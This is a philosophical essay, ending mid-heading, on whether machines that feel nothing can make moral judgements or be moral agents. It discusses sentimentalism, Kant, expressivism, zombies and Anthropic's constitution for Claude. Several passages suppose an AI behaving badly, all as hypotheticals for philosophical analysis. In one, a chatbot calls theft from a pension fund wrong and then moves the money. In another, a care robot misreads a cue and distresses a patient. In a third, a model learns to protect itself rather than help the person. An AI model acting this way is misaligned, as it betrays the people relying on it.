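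Other defenders of rules never claimed that people could apply them mechanically. *Virtues and Rules* calls the attack on "mechanical" rules one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Brad Hooker, a *rule-consequentialist*, thinks, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. He grants that seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and interpretation. Kantians likewise think people need judgement to apply the categorical imperative and to decide how to carry out open-ended duties such as helping others.

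People who give these replies accept that morality is not strictly codifiable, because somebody still has to judge how the rules apply, but they don't accept that this judgement takes emotion. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that there cannot be a rule for applying every rule, since that rule would need another rule for its own application, and so on. He concluded that people need a talent for judgement, which practice can sharpen. He was thinking of doctors and judges as well as morality, and a doctor who recognises an unusual case of appendicitis does not obviously rely on a feeling to do it.

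### An argument against every possible machine

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability to argue against autonomous weapons. Their argument has two premises:

- A machine could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable.
- Moral judgement is not codifiable.

It follows that no machine could exercise moral judgement, and they think this would remain true however far the technology advanced. They support the second premise with McDowell and Dancy, but also with friends of moral theory such as Hooker. They accept that a weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier about the facts, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel, and fewer in carrying out a decision. They think it would still make moral mistakes. (They add that it could not act for the right reasons, which is a question about moral agency.)

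The three philosophers mention several things the machine might lack: consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to each other until they cohere. They leave open which of these moral judgement requires. They do not claim that the machine falls short because it lacks emotion, so someone could accept their whole argument and still deny that morality depends on emotions.

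Their first premise is the weaker one. They defend it by pointing out that programmers build machines out of explicit instructions, but those instructions need not be moral rules. Nobody has written satisfactory rules for telling dogs from cats in photographs, because both come in so many shapes, colours and poses. Engineers instead wrote instructions for learning the difference from labelled photographs, and the resulting programs tell the animals apart very well. Each program is a finite set of instructions, none of which is a rule about dogs. Yet nobody concludes from the lack of such rules that a machine needs emotions to recognise a dog.

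### Learning from examples

Engineers could train a care robot in a similar way. For example, they could collect 50,000 conversations between carers and people with dementia, and ask experienced nurses to rate each reply. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, takes in the start of a conversation and assigns probabilities to possible replies. Training repeatedly changes the numbers slightly to make the replies the nurses liked more probable. The robot might then give Mrs Ellis a good answer in a situation that appears nowhere in the records. Nobody has given it a rule about lying, and the procedure doesn't require it to feel anything. The effect of one feature can also depend on many others, so Dancy's point about reasons doesn't rule out building such a robot.

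Railton thinks machine ethics should take this direction, partly because children learn morality in a similar way, rather than from a code adults give them. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures question authority figures' rules that seem unduly harmful or unfair, which they could hardly do if they had only memorised what they were told. He compares this learning to how children pick up language, largely from hearing it and with little explicit instruction.

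He also offers informal evidence that adults' moral judgements go beyond the rules they can state. He polled students in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan about runaway trolleys. Around 80% would divert a trolley from five workers to a side track where it will kill one, but around 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. A proposed rule against using somebody as a means to save others does not fit these responses, because around 80% would also divert the trolley on to a loop where it stops only because it hits someone. The proposal that people recoil from using muscular force on a victim does not fit them either, because 60% to 70% also refused to beckon to a distant man so that he would step in front of the trolley.

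Railton suggests that the students were imagining what kind of person would do such a thing. When polled, most said they would trust a roommate less for pushing the man or beckoning to him, but not for diverting the trolley. Railton calls these polls only suggestive, and they measure students' opinions, which may be wrong. If he is right, the students follow something like a rule, roughly "do what a trustworthy person would do", but nobody can apply it without judgement.

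The students also expected to feel shame after pushing or beckoning, and guilt after diverting the trolley. People may therefore use feelings when they imagine such cases. Railton argues that a machine could do without them by modelling what other people want and giving weight to their goals. It would not need to relive their experiences, just as a translation program could render "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgic. He also points out that companies and governments make commitments and hold themselves to norms, although they have no feelings. This comparison is less convincing, because the people who run companies and governments do have feelings.

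Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what a situation calls for, is based on neither rules nor generalisations. They conclude that a machine doesn't have it, whether it follows programmed rules or generalises from past cases. But people seem to acquire practical wisdom from past cases too. McDowell describes a pupil who sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and can then go on to new ones. He denies that the pupil has to guess a hidden formula.

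His account does suggest a better objection. He says that such teaching relies on a common human nature and shared forms of life, which the robot lacks. Suppose the carers in the records usually told the truth in the morning, when most patients were clearer. The network might have learned to respond to clear-headedness or to the time of day, and either would fit the records equally well. If Mrs Ellis is most confused when she wakes up, the robot might tell her at breakfast that Tom is dead. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, it would have agreed with its teachers up to that point.

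Feelings plausibly help people reach similar judgements. McDowell quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who thought that people understand one another because they share, among other things, "routes of interest and feeling". A carer who has lost someone herself is unlikely to think that the time on the clock is what matters about Mrs Ellis's question. But feelings may not be the only way to reach such agreement, since more varied examples might also teach the network to ignore the clock. McDowell himself resists the idea that, because seeing what matters depends on our emotional make-up, it is less than genuine knowledge.

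In 2022 Misselhorn advised engineers to confine purely learned moral systems to the laboratory, partly because they might learn the wrong lesson. Their behaviour is also hard to predict or to explain afterwards. She saw more promise in hybrid approaches, in which designers choose a framework of values and the machine learns to adapt it to particular contexts.

Anthropic trains Claude, a publicly available language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text), partly with a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but thinks they fail to cover every situation. It also worries that a model might learn unintended lessons from a narrow rule.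 For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Honesty is not one of them, but Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and how to put things kindly. A care robot that met this standard would not tell Mrs Ellis that Tom was at the shops, but it could ask her about him. The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only tests can establish how Claude behaves.

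A programmer in 2010 could have done little to make a program follow an instruction to put things kindly. A language model can use the instruction because it has learned from human writing how people apply the word "kindly". That knowledge is at least part of the understanding that Railton finds missing from principles themselves.

Coeckelbergh's claim that engineers could at most program emotionless robots to follow rules is therefore out of date. He considered that robots might learn to appear emotional, but not that a machine that may feel nothing could learn moral distinctions from examples. His warning still applies to robots that only follow rules, such as one that switches off a crying child's light at eight, but a trained system can fail in other ways, such as by mistaking the time of day for a reason. The failure of moral codes doesn't support his claim that morality depends on emotions,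 because emotion isn't the only alternative to a code. That claim needs a separate argument, for instance that a moral judgement itself contains a feeling.

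## What a moral judgement is, and whether it contains a feeling

Someone who sees a man kick a dog believes that his foot hit the dog and judges that he did wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this judgement is just another belief. *As You Were* (2018) describes the two options as a cognitive, belief-like state and a non-cognitive state closer to desire or emotion. A machine without feelings might be able to make the judgement if it is a belief, but if it is a felt emotion, the machine can only produce the sentence "He did wrong" without making the judgement.

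Many theories fall between these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses the word "sentiment" for emotions and feelings, but also for desires, plans and dispositions to have any of these. A plan to leave work at five is a sentiment in this sense, even if having it doesn't feel like anything. So we should ask of each theory whether a moral judgement needs affect and whether that affect has to be felt.

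### Hume and the feeling of blame

In Book III of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume asks his readers to consider a wilful murder. He argues that they can examine the killer's motives, the weapon and the death without finding the wrongness, and that they find it only when they notice their own feeling of disapproval. Hume also argues that moral views move people to act and that reason alone never does, so morality can't come from reason alone. On his theory, the feeling of blame at least causes the judgement that the murder was wrong, and may be the judgement itself.

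For Hume, not every dislike is a moral judgement. A builder may hate a rival because her honest prices have lost him a contract, but he makes a moral judgement only when he sets his own interests aside and considers her character in general. Through sympathy, he then shares the pleasure of the customers who benefit from her honesty. People also correct for distance, since they sympathise more with friends than with strangers. They correct for luck too, so they don't think worse of a generous woman because she is in prison and can't help anybody. Hume admits that people sometimes correct what they say without being able to change what they feel.

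Hume thinks that a good deal of reasoning often has to come before the feeling, and a machine without feelings could do much of that reasoning. Software might work out who kicked the dog, whether he meant to, and how badly he hurt it. But nothing in the software would amount to disapproval. If a robot said "He was wrong to do that", it would at best be repeating the kind of verdict that people reach by feeling.

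One argument for sentimentalism is that people condemn much the same things that make them angry anyway, some of which also anger apes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that sentimentalists can easily explain this match, while for rationalists it is a coincidence. Rationalists can reply that anger and reason may match because both respond to the same harm, just as a burn hurts and a doctor can also work out that it is bad for the skin.

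Other theories in this family attribute the feeling to someone other than the person judging. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to judge an act wrong is to believe that an ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and consistent, would react to it in a certain way. He left open whether the reaction is an emotion. A machine without feelings could perhaps have this belief, just as a woman born deaf can believe that an orchestra would sound out of tune. But it's unclear why the belief would motivate anyone. The philosopher Richard Joyce remarks that someone might be as unmoved by it as by the belief that drunken Vikings would mock what she was doing.

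Adam Smith, Hume's friend and fellow sentimentalist, thought people should consult an imagined impartial spectator before they act. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests that a dispassionate AI adviser could supplement this spectator with a wider view of the world, while people remain responsible for the decision. He also thinks the adviser would have to understand emotions as well as follow moral rules. Part of the dispute is whether a machine could understand emotions without having any.

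### Emotional dispositions and rules with feelings behind them

A surgeon can think torture is wrong even while she is asleep or concentrating on an operation. She feels no disapproval at those times, so her judgement can't simply be a present feeling. The philosopher Jesse Prinz avoids this problem by holding that to judge an act wrong is to be disposed to feel emotions of disapproval towards it. The surgeon can have this disposition without feeling disapproval at the time, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking. She would feel angry or disgusted if she saw somebody torture a prisoner, and guilty or ashamed if she did it herself.

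Prinz, in *Naturalizing Metaethics* (2015), argues that psychological evidence can help decide between theories of morality, and that it currently favours a relativist form of sentimentalism. He and Hanno Sauer have both argued that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that this is best explained if the judgements consist of emotions. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that they are either. Eggers adds that even if they were both, it would not follow that moral judgements consist of emotions. Similarly, a smoke alarm could sound whenever there was smoke, and at no other time, without its noise consisting of smoke.

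On Prinz's theory, a machine with no emotions would make no moral judgements. It's less clear that the emotions would have to be felt. A disposition need not feel like anything, and Prinz argued in *Gut Reactions* (2004) that emotions are perceptions of changes in one's own body, and that these perceptions can be unconscious. A machine's main difficulty might then be that it lacks the right kind of body. Prinz's evidence comes from human beings, though, so it could show what moral judgement consists of in people without showing that nothing else could do the same job in a machine.

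Shaun Nichols gives emotion a less direct role. He thinks people have a general ability to follow rules, and also have aversions that are not in themselves moral, such as distress at other people's suffering. They treat a rule as moral rather than conventional when it forbids something that would upset them even without the rule. For example, a child may accept that her teacher could allow pupils to wear pyjamas to school, but not that the teacher could make it all right to hit another child. On Nichols's theory, this is because another child's tears upset her whatever the teacher says.

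Under this theory, a magistrate dealing with her fortieth theft of the week can make a moral judgement without feeling anything, because feelings support the rule against stealing but need not accompany each use of it. The theory is probably incomplete, though, because disgust also supports the rule against spitting into one's own glass at dinner, and few people would call that a moral rule.

A language model could learn from human writing which rules people treat as more than conventions. It could then class hitting as a moral wrong and wearing pyjamas as a breach of convention, but the feelings behind the distinction would be other people's. Nichols describes human psychology, so his theory does not settle whether the model would be making a moral judgement. One point in the model's favour is that people also learn many of their moral rules from others. Sophie de Grouchy, a sentimentalist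 who wrote in 1798, thought that we obey general moral sentiments without recalling how we first formed them. But a girl whose parents taught her that it was fine to beat servants might still be upset by a beating, and this could make her doubt what she had learned. A machine without aversions would need some other reason to doubt what it had learned.

### Judgement as the work of reason

For Kant, to judge an act wrong is to recognise that reason forbids it. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he imagines a kind man whose grief has removed his sympathy for others. The man still sees that he ought to help a stranger in need, and he does so. If the judgement had consisted of sympathy, it would have disappeared with it. Kant also thinks that moral requirements apply to every rational being, which would be hard to explain if they depended on feelings that some rational beings might lack. A sentimentalist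 such as Prinz could answer that the grieving man is still disposed to feel guilty if he walks past.

Kant's theory therefore allows, in principle, for a rational machine that makes moral judgements without feeling. But the machine would have to be free and impose the moral law on itself, and software does not meet those conditions merely by following a principle.

Kant also gives feeling a larger role in human morality than his reputation suggests. He describes respect for the moral law as a feeling that reason itself produces, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he writes that a person with no receptivity to moral feeling would be morally dead. People need this feeling partly because they have desires that resist the law. A being with no such desires would have what Kant calls a *holy will*. It would always act as the moral law requires, so the word "ought" would not apply to it.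 Alejandro Rosas suggests in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues 2019) that people might be able to create a machine with a holy will, free of human selfishness and nepotism. If he is right, a machine could judge well which acts are good without ever finding duty hard.

Michael Smith, a modern rationalist who doesn't follow Kant, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when a person judges that she ought to do something, she believes that a fully informed and rational version of herself would want her to do it. On this theory, a man who thinks he ought to repay his sister believes that such a version of himself would want him to repay her. If he has no wish to do so, he is incoherent by his own standards, and becoming more rational would give him the wish. Smith can thus connect moral judgement with motivation without treating the judgement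 as an emotion.

Smith does not think of desires as feelings either. He distinguishes them from beliefs by what they do. Suppose a driver wants her car to work and believes it does, but turns the key and hears nothing. She gives up the belief but keeps the desire, which moves her to ring a mechanic. A machine could plausibly have states that work in these two ways. It is harder to say what a given machine would want if it were fully rational. Smith hopes that all fully rational beings would want the same things, in which case the machine's original goals would not matter. If he is wrong, a machine designed to sell insurance might conclude only that a more rational version of itself would want to sell more insurance.

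Rationalists can also accept that judgement may be fast and automatic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua May argues that people often infer that an act is wrong quickly and unconsciously, from features such as whether the person meant to do harm. If he is right, the speed of the passer-by's reaction to the kick is not evidence that a feeling caused it.

### Expressing an attitude or a plan

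Expressivists think that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing in the same way that "The sun is shining" expresses a belief about the weather. Neither sentence reports the speaker's state of mind, as "I disapprove of stealing" or "I believe that the sun is shining" would.

The difference between expressing and reporting an attitude matters when people disagree. Suppose Ann says that eating people is wrong and Beth says that it isn't. If each were only reporting her own attitudes, both could be telling the truth, and they would have nothing to argue about. Expressivists can say that Ann and Beth disagree in attitude, as a couple do when one wants to live in the city and the other in the country. The difference also affects how we understand a robot with no attitudes that says "Stealing is wrong". If moral sentences report disapproval, the robot is saying something false about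 itself, whereas if they express disapproval, it has no attitude to express.

A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, wrote in 1936 of a special ethical feeling. But horror at a massacre, irritation with a queue-jumper and a calm conviction that tax fraud is wrong do not seem to share a single feeling. Kauppinen (2009) observes that expressivists have therefore generally tried to define moral attitudes by their functional role, or what they do in a person's mind. This makes it easier for expressivists to accept that machines could make moral judgements, because a state could have the right role whether or not anybody felt it.

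Allan Gibbard, for example, proposed in 1990 that to think stealing wrong is to think it rational for a thief to feel guilty and for other people to resent him, unless he has an excuse such as ignorance. To think a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it. Someone accepts a norm if they tend to act and feel in line with it and are prepared to avow it when discussing what to do. On this theory, a historian can judge that a king was wrong to break a treaty in 1420 without resenting him, as long as she accepts norms on which resentment would make sense.

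Gibbard later described normative thoughts as contingency plans, both for situations that may arise and for others that never will, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. Suppose a care robot has settled on telling patients the truth when they sincerely ask for it. The plan controls what the robot says, and the robot defends it when a nurse objects. This is close to what Gibbard describes, and his description doesn't mention a felt state. A thermostat is much further from it because, although its setting controls the heating, it can't consider other settings or discuss them with anyone.

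Guilt is a harder case, because a robot that can't feel guilty can't sensibly plan to feel guilty tomorrow. It might still plan what to feel if it were a person who had stolen something, just as a historian can plan what to do if he were Caesar. A critic could reply that nobody can make such a plan without knowing what guilt is like, or that only a conscious being can plan anything, and expressivism alone doesn't settle either point.

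Some philosophers also doubt that the functional definitions work. Nichols objects in *Sentimentalism naturalized* that contemporary sentimentalist theories are too complicated to describe everyday moral judgement. A four-year-old can think it wrong to hit the dog long before she has views about when guilt is rational. Kauppinen thinks expressivists should return to Hume and Adam Smith and identify moral attitudes by the process that typically produces them, rather than by their functional roles. That process is impartial sympathy with the emotional reactions of the people affected. If sympathy involves sharing feelings, his proposal would again exclude a machine that has none.

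### The amoralist

Imagine an accountant called Victor who steals from his firm's pension fund. He says that this is wrong because retired cleaners will lose their savings, and he can say which similar schemes would be less bad, but he doesn't care. Philosophers call someone like Victor an *amoralist*. He is a problem for motivational internalists, who think that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it.

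Internalists deny that Victor judges his theft wrong, and suggest that he may mean only that other people call it wrong. Michael Smith compares the amoralist with someone blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of an instrument. She can say which tomatoes are red, but we may doubt whether she fully grasps the concept of red.

Internalism is also a premise in the best-known argument that moral judgements are not beliefs:

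1. Moral judgements in themselves move people to act, at least somewhat.
2. Beliefs alone don't move anybody, and only states such as desires do.
3. So moral judgements consist, at least in part, of states such as desires.

McDowell rejects the second premise, because he thinks that seeing a reason to help can be enough to move a kind person. But even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is not about feelings. An internalist might add that something must underlie a disposition to act, as the structure of glass underlies its fragility, and that in people this is emotion. Perhaps it is, but glass, ice and biscuits are all fragile despite having different structures, and something other than emotion could likewise underlie the same disposition in a machine.

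Externalists believe what Victor says. They think that moral judgement usually comes with motivation because most people also want to do what is right, and that Victor lacks this separate desire. Adina Roskies defended externalism in 2003 by appealing to people who seem to make normal moral judgements without being moved by them. *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths* (Tovar-Bohórquez, 2026) describes her view as being that motivation can accompany moral judgement but is not part of it. She also objects to weaker versions of internalism, such as the claim that moral judgements move anyone who is rational. This claim is trivially true if internalists call a person irrational merely because his judgement doesn't move him.

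Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that psychopaths' moral statements are not authentic judgements. Tovar-Bohórquez similarly thinks that psychopaths make many of these statements strategically, using their knowledge of the norms around them, and that a psychopath's own judgements show in how he usually behaves. Whether real psychopaths are like Victor is a question for clinical evidence, but the proposed distinction also applies to machines. A chatbot has learned what people call wrong from an enormous number of sentences, and it could produce the right answer by predicting what people would say.

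Suppose a chatbot writes "Stealing from a pension fund is wrong". For an externalist, the important question is whether it believes this. We could check whether it applies the idea to unfamiliar frauds, draws conclusions from it, and withdraws the accusation on learning that the money belonged to the person who took it. If it does all this, its indifference would not count against its having the belief.

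An internalist would also want to know whether the state that produces the sentence affects what the system does. Engineers could give the system control of a simulated pension fund and ask it to divert some money. A refusal alone would not settle the question, since a separate filter might have blocked the transfer. But if the engineers changed the internal state that produces the sentence and the system then stopped refusing, that would be some evidence that the judgement and the motivation were connected. If the system called the theft wrong and then moved the money, it would resemble Victor. Neither result would establish whether the system felt anything. Internalism therefore gives a reason to doubt that a machine's moral sentences express judgements when its actions contradict them, but extending that doubt to every machine without feelings would take a further argument.

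### The case for robots without emotions

Some machine ethicists think a machine's lack of emotion is an advantage. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, argue that emotions can interfere with working out the right action and with doing it. They want robots to follow an explicit ethical principle, which a program can learn from cases on which ethicists agree, and to cite it to justify what they do. In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, they add that humans evolved to favour themselves and their own groups, and that engineers can design machines without this bias. They accept that their robots would not be full ethical agents, and even welcome this, because they don't want robots to be able to act unethically. If a robot did act unethically, they would blame its designers.

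The Andersons illustrate the advantages with *act utilitarianism*, the theory that the right act is the one likely to bring about the greatest net good. A machine could calculate the value of each option with this formula:

total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

Intensity runs from −2 to 2. Suppose a care robot can go to only one of two residents. Mr Shah is shouting because he can't find the television remote. Going to him would bring relief of intensity 1 for 10 minutes with a probability of 90%, which comes to 9. Mrs Lund is lying quietly with a bad hip. Moving her pillow would bring relief of intensity 2 for 30 minutes with a probability of 50%, which comes to 30. The robot goes to Mrs Lund. A tired nurse who was fond of Mr Shah, or who just wanted the shouting to stop, might not. (The Andersons regard this theory only as a good starting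 point, since maximising pleasure can violate people's rights. They prefer a set of duties like Ross's, with a learned principle for cases in which the duties conflict.)

The sum can include Mrs Lund's pain only if somebody has already noticed it. The Andersons set aside how a machine would gather such information, which they regard as a challenge for AI research in general, separable from computing the right action. But much of moral skill may lie in noticing what needs attention. A nurse who feels uneasy because Mrs Lund has been quiet all morning may check on her before knowing what is wrong. Gert (2015), in *Moral sentimentalism*, describes theories on which sentiments detect objective properties, much as our capacity to feel heat detects heat. If these theories are right, a designer who removes emotion to get rid of bias may also remove the means of finding out what matters.

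The comparison with heat also suggests how the Andersons could respond. People first identified heat by feeling it, but later learned what it was and made thermometers, which feel nothing and are more accurate than a hand. The Andersons grant that human beings need empathy to be sensitive to suffering, and that empathy requires having had similar emotions. But they see no clear reason why a machine could not learn to take suffering into account without having had such emotions. For example, a system that monitored Mrs Lund's breathing, posture and face might detect her pain sooner than the nurse, and would not be distracted by Mr Shah.

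Pain may be easier to detect in this way than wrongness. Thermometers work because heat can be measured without relying on anyone's sensations. McDowell thinks values are more like colours, except that a value merits a certain response and does not merely tend to cause it. If so, a machine for detecting wrongness would have to identify what merits indignation, which is not always what makes people indignant. It might still do this without feeling indignant, just as software can sort ripe tomatoes by colour although it presumably has no experience of red. But the software's designers rely on people who see red to check the sorting, and a moral detector might similarly depend on people with feelings to correct it, especially in new kinds of case. Feeling could then be necessary for moral judgement to exist at all, even if not every judge needs to have feelings.

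The table gives each theory's implications for a machine that feels nothing. Plans and desires do not count as affect here.

| What a moral judgement is | Does it need affect? | Must the affect be felt? | Can a machine that feels nothing make one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling of blame or approval (classical sentimentalism) | Yes | Yes, in the basic case | No |
| A disposition to emotions of disapproval (modern sentimentalism) | Yes | Not necessarily | Only if it can have unfelt emotions, which may take a body |
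| The use of a rule with affect behind it | Yes, behind the rule | Not when applying the rule | It can apply the rules, but the affect behind them is other people's |
| Recognition of what reason forbids (Kantian rationalism) | Not in principle, though humans need moral feeling | No, except in humans | Yes, if it is a free and rational agent |
| A belief about what one would want if fully rational | No | No | Possibly, if it has beliefs and desires |
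| Acceptance of a norm or plan (expressivism) | No, though the norms may concern guilt and resentment | No | Possibly, if the norm or plan governs what it does |

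## Whether a being that feels nothing can be a moral agent

According to some theories, a machine that feels nothing could make moral judgements. A moral agent also acts for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. Many philosophers think that a being without experience could never be a moral agent, however well it behaved. Such a being would have no felt emotions, though it might have functional ones.

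### Zombies as moral agents

Philosophers often discuss this question using an imaginary creature called a *zombie*, which works exactly like a person but has no experiences. A zombie duplicate of a nurse called Nina would scream when it touched a hot pan and cry at sad films, but it would feel no pain or sadness. In some versions, the zombie copies a person molecule for molecule. In others, it copies only how her mind functions, like Block's imagined robot with a silicon brain.

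Zombies became well known through the argument that if a physical duplicate of Nina could lack experience, then experience must be something in addition to the physical world. Many philosophers deny that such a duplicate is possible. The question about morality may only require that we can imagine one, because comparing Nina with her duplicate separates experience from all the functions that normally come with it.

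Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether a zombie, a duplicate of a person that feels nothing, would be a moral agent. It could give money to charity without feeling joy, or betray a friend without feeling guilt. Being able to do good and harm would not be enough to make it a moral agent, since a hurricane can do both. She concludes that the zombie would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are not either, because they resemble zombies in the tasks they take over from people.

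Véliz starts from the view that moral agents are autonomous and accountable. Philosophers have used "autonomy" in at least eight ways, but she thinks most of them are irrelevant here. A tornado, for example, moves without human help but isn't an agent of any kind. To be autonomous in the relevant sense, a being must govern itself and respond to reasons. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and carries them for her. Véliz argues that the woman's struggle is not a reason for the robot, because the robot doesn't want to relieve her arms and has no idea what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. Similarly, an algorithm that finds customers for bad private colleges by looking for poor people who have clicked on payday loan advertisements can't wonder whether this is right or look for a more ethical job.

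The college algorithm is a poor test of whether feeling matters, though. It can't change jobs because it can do only one thing, and making it feel pain wouldn't change that. Nina's duplicate could resign from a hospital that mistreated its patients, and would do so whenever Nina would. Véliz accepts that zombies would appear to govern themselves and respond to reasons, so she needs a different argument against them. She imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain. She thinks that for a machine without feelings, values could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. On her view, a being that doesn't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

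She requires moral agents to know what some pleasures and pains are like, because they use this knowledge when they decide what to do. They imagine the bodily damage they might cause and flinch, or imagine pleasing someone they love and smile. She does not require them to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour.

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that nobody can use the concept of moral wrongness correctly without mastering when certain emotions are warranted, and that this takes experience of moral emotions. Semler (2025) describes and criticises this argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Like Michael Smith in his discussion of the amoralist, Rodogno uses the example of a blind woman who identifies colours with an instrument. She can work out most of what sighted people infer about colours, but Rodogno thinks she can't grasp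 why some colours make people happy or calm, since that depends on how the colours look. Someone who had never felt a moral emotion might likewise sort acts correctly into right and wrong and still miss part of what wrongness is.

### Doing right for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that no machine could exercise moral judgement because nobody can codify it. They also have another argument, which *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* says applies even to weapons whose moral decisions are as good as people's.

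Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser describe a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only enemy fighters, so he does only what a decent soldier would have done. Most people would still think his commander should send somebody else if she can. The three philosophers think it is also objectionable to deploy a sociopath who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care that he is killing people, and that an autonomous weapon resembles him. It has no bad motives, but it doesn't act for good reasons either, because it can't take anything as a reason. To do so, it would need something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of an act, or would at least have to find the fact salient when considering the act. They deny that a machine can have either attitude. Purves and Jenkins, with Brian Talbot, later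 argued that robots can't act for reasons because they lack consciousness.

They allow that using such weapons might still be permissible, since a large enough reduction in mistakes might outweigh the objection. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons. A weapon that can't act for a wrong reason may therefore be morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This is a good argument about whether to send soldiers or autonomous weapons to war, but it leaves open whether a machine could ever act for a moral reason.

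### Building an agent without experience

Semler thinks a being that feels nothing could be a moral agent. She imagines computer scientists asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent, when the team has no way to give it phenomenal consciousness. She argues that four capacities the robot would need could each exist without experience. She accepts that it would need access consciousness, so that its memory and reasoning could use the information it had.

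The robot must first be able to act. On the standard theory, a person acts intentionally when her beliefs, desires and intentions cause what she does in the right way. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. The most popular theories define beliefs as internal representations, as patterns of behaviour, or by their causes and effects, and none of these definitions refers to experience. An intention may be no more than a plan. Desires are a harder case, because a craving for a cigarette certainly feels like something. But a lecturer who wants a marker so she can write on the whiteboard may feel nothing in particular, and her desire still makes her pick one up.

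These people are all conscious, so a critic could say that their unfelt states count as beliefs and desires only because they belong to someone who has experiences. But the critic would then have to reject the popular theories of belief, which don't require a believer to have experiences.

Moral agents also need moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack concepts such as wrongness. Semler thinks having a concept takes more than producing the right word. Someone who can think dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should at least be able to tell a moral rule from a conventional one. Experience seems irrelevant to some of the concepts that morality uses, such as equality and democracy. Others are connected with experience but don't depend on it, just as a person can have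 the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any.

Semler thinks Rodogno asks too much. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people and study the neural mechanism that makes it do so. She might even guess that red suggests anger, because fire and blood are red. Semler also mentions Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they take for granted that she already had the concept of red.

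The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose Aleks can get home by a quick route on which he would injure a bystander or a slow one on which he would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against the quick route, and let it change what he does. He must also be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. Semler thinks none of this requires feeling. People often learn that someone is in pain from her face or voice, but they can also learn it from a third person, and a robot might recognise the neural signs of pain.

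Véliz objects that responding to a reason involves feeling moved by it. Semler agrees that feelings often help people notice a moral problem and act in time. But if we learned that a colleague had made a long series of sensible moral decisions, adapting to each new situation, without being influenced by feelings, we would hardly conclude that she had ignored the reasons. Feelings sometimes mislead people, as when a frightened soldier shoots too soon.

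Neither the colleague nor the sociopathic soldier feels anything when deciding, but she gives weight to other people's interests and he doesn't care whether they live or die. Our unease about sending him to war may therefore come from his indifference rather than his lack of feeling. The two usually go together in real people, so we can easily mistake one for the other. A machine without feelings might still give great weight to people's lives in everything it did, so Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would need a further argument to show that it must be indifferent.

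Finally, the robot must understand morality. A man could follow a moral rulebook perfectly, weighing each consideration as instructed, without understanding the reasons for its rules. The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities, including following another person's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. For example, a girl who understands why she shouldn't read her sister's diary can work out why it is wrong to look through a friend's phone, and why it would be different if the friend had asked her to find a photograph on it. These are abilities to reason, and nothing in Hills's description requires a feeling.

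Some philosophers think that understanding also requires *affective empathy*, sharing what another person feels. Semler thinks that *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what the other person feels, provides enough information. She also doubts that people understand others mainly by extending their own experiences. A woman who has sometimes been sad does not thereby understand depression, and someone with depression could fairly object if she claimed to. A man can understand why it matters how his workplace treats women, although he has never worked there as a woman. If we said he couldn't, we would excuse him too easily for failing to.

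### Having the concept of pain without having felt any

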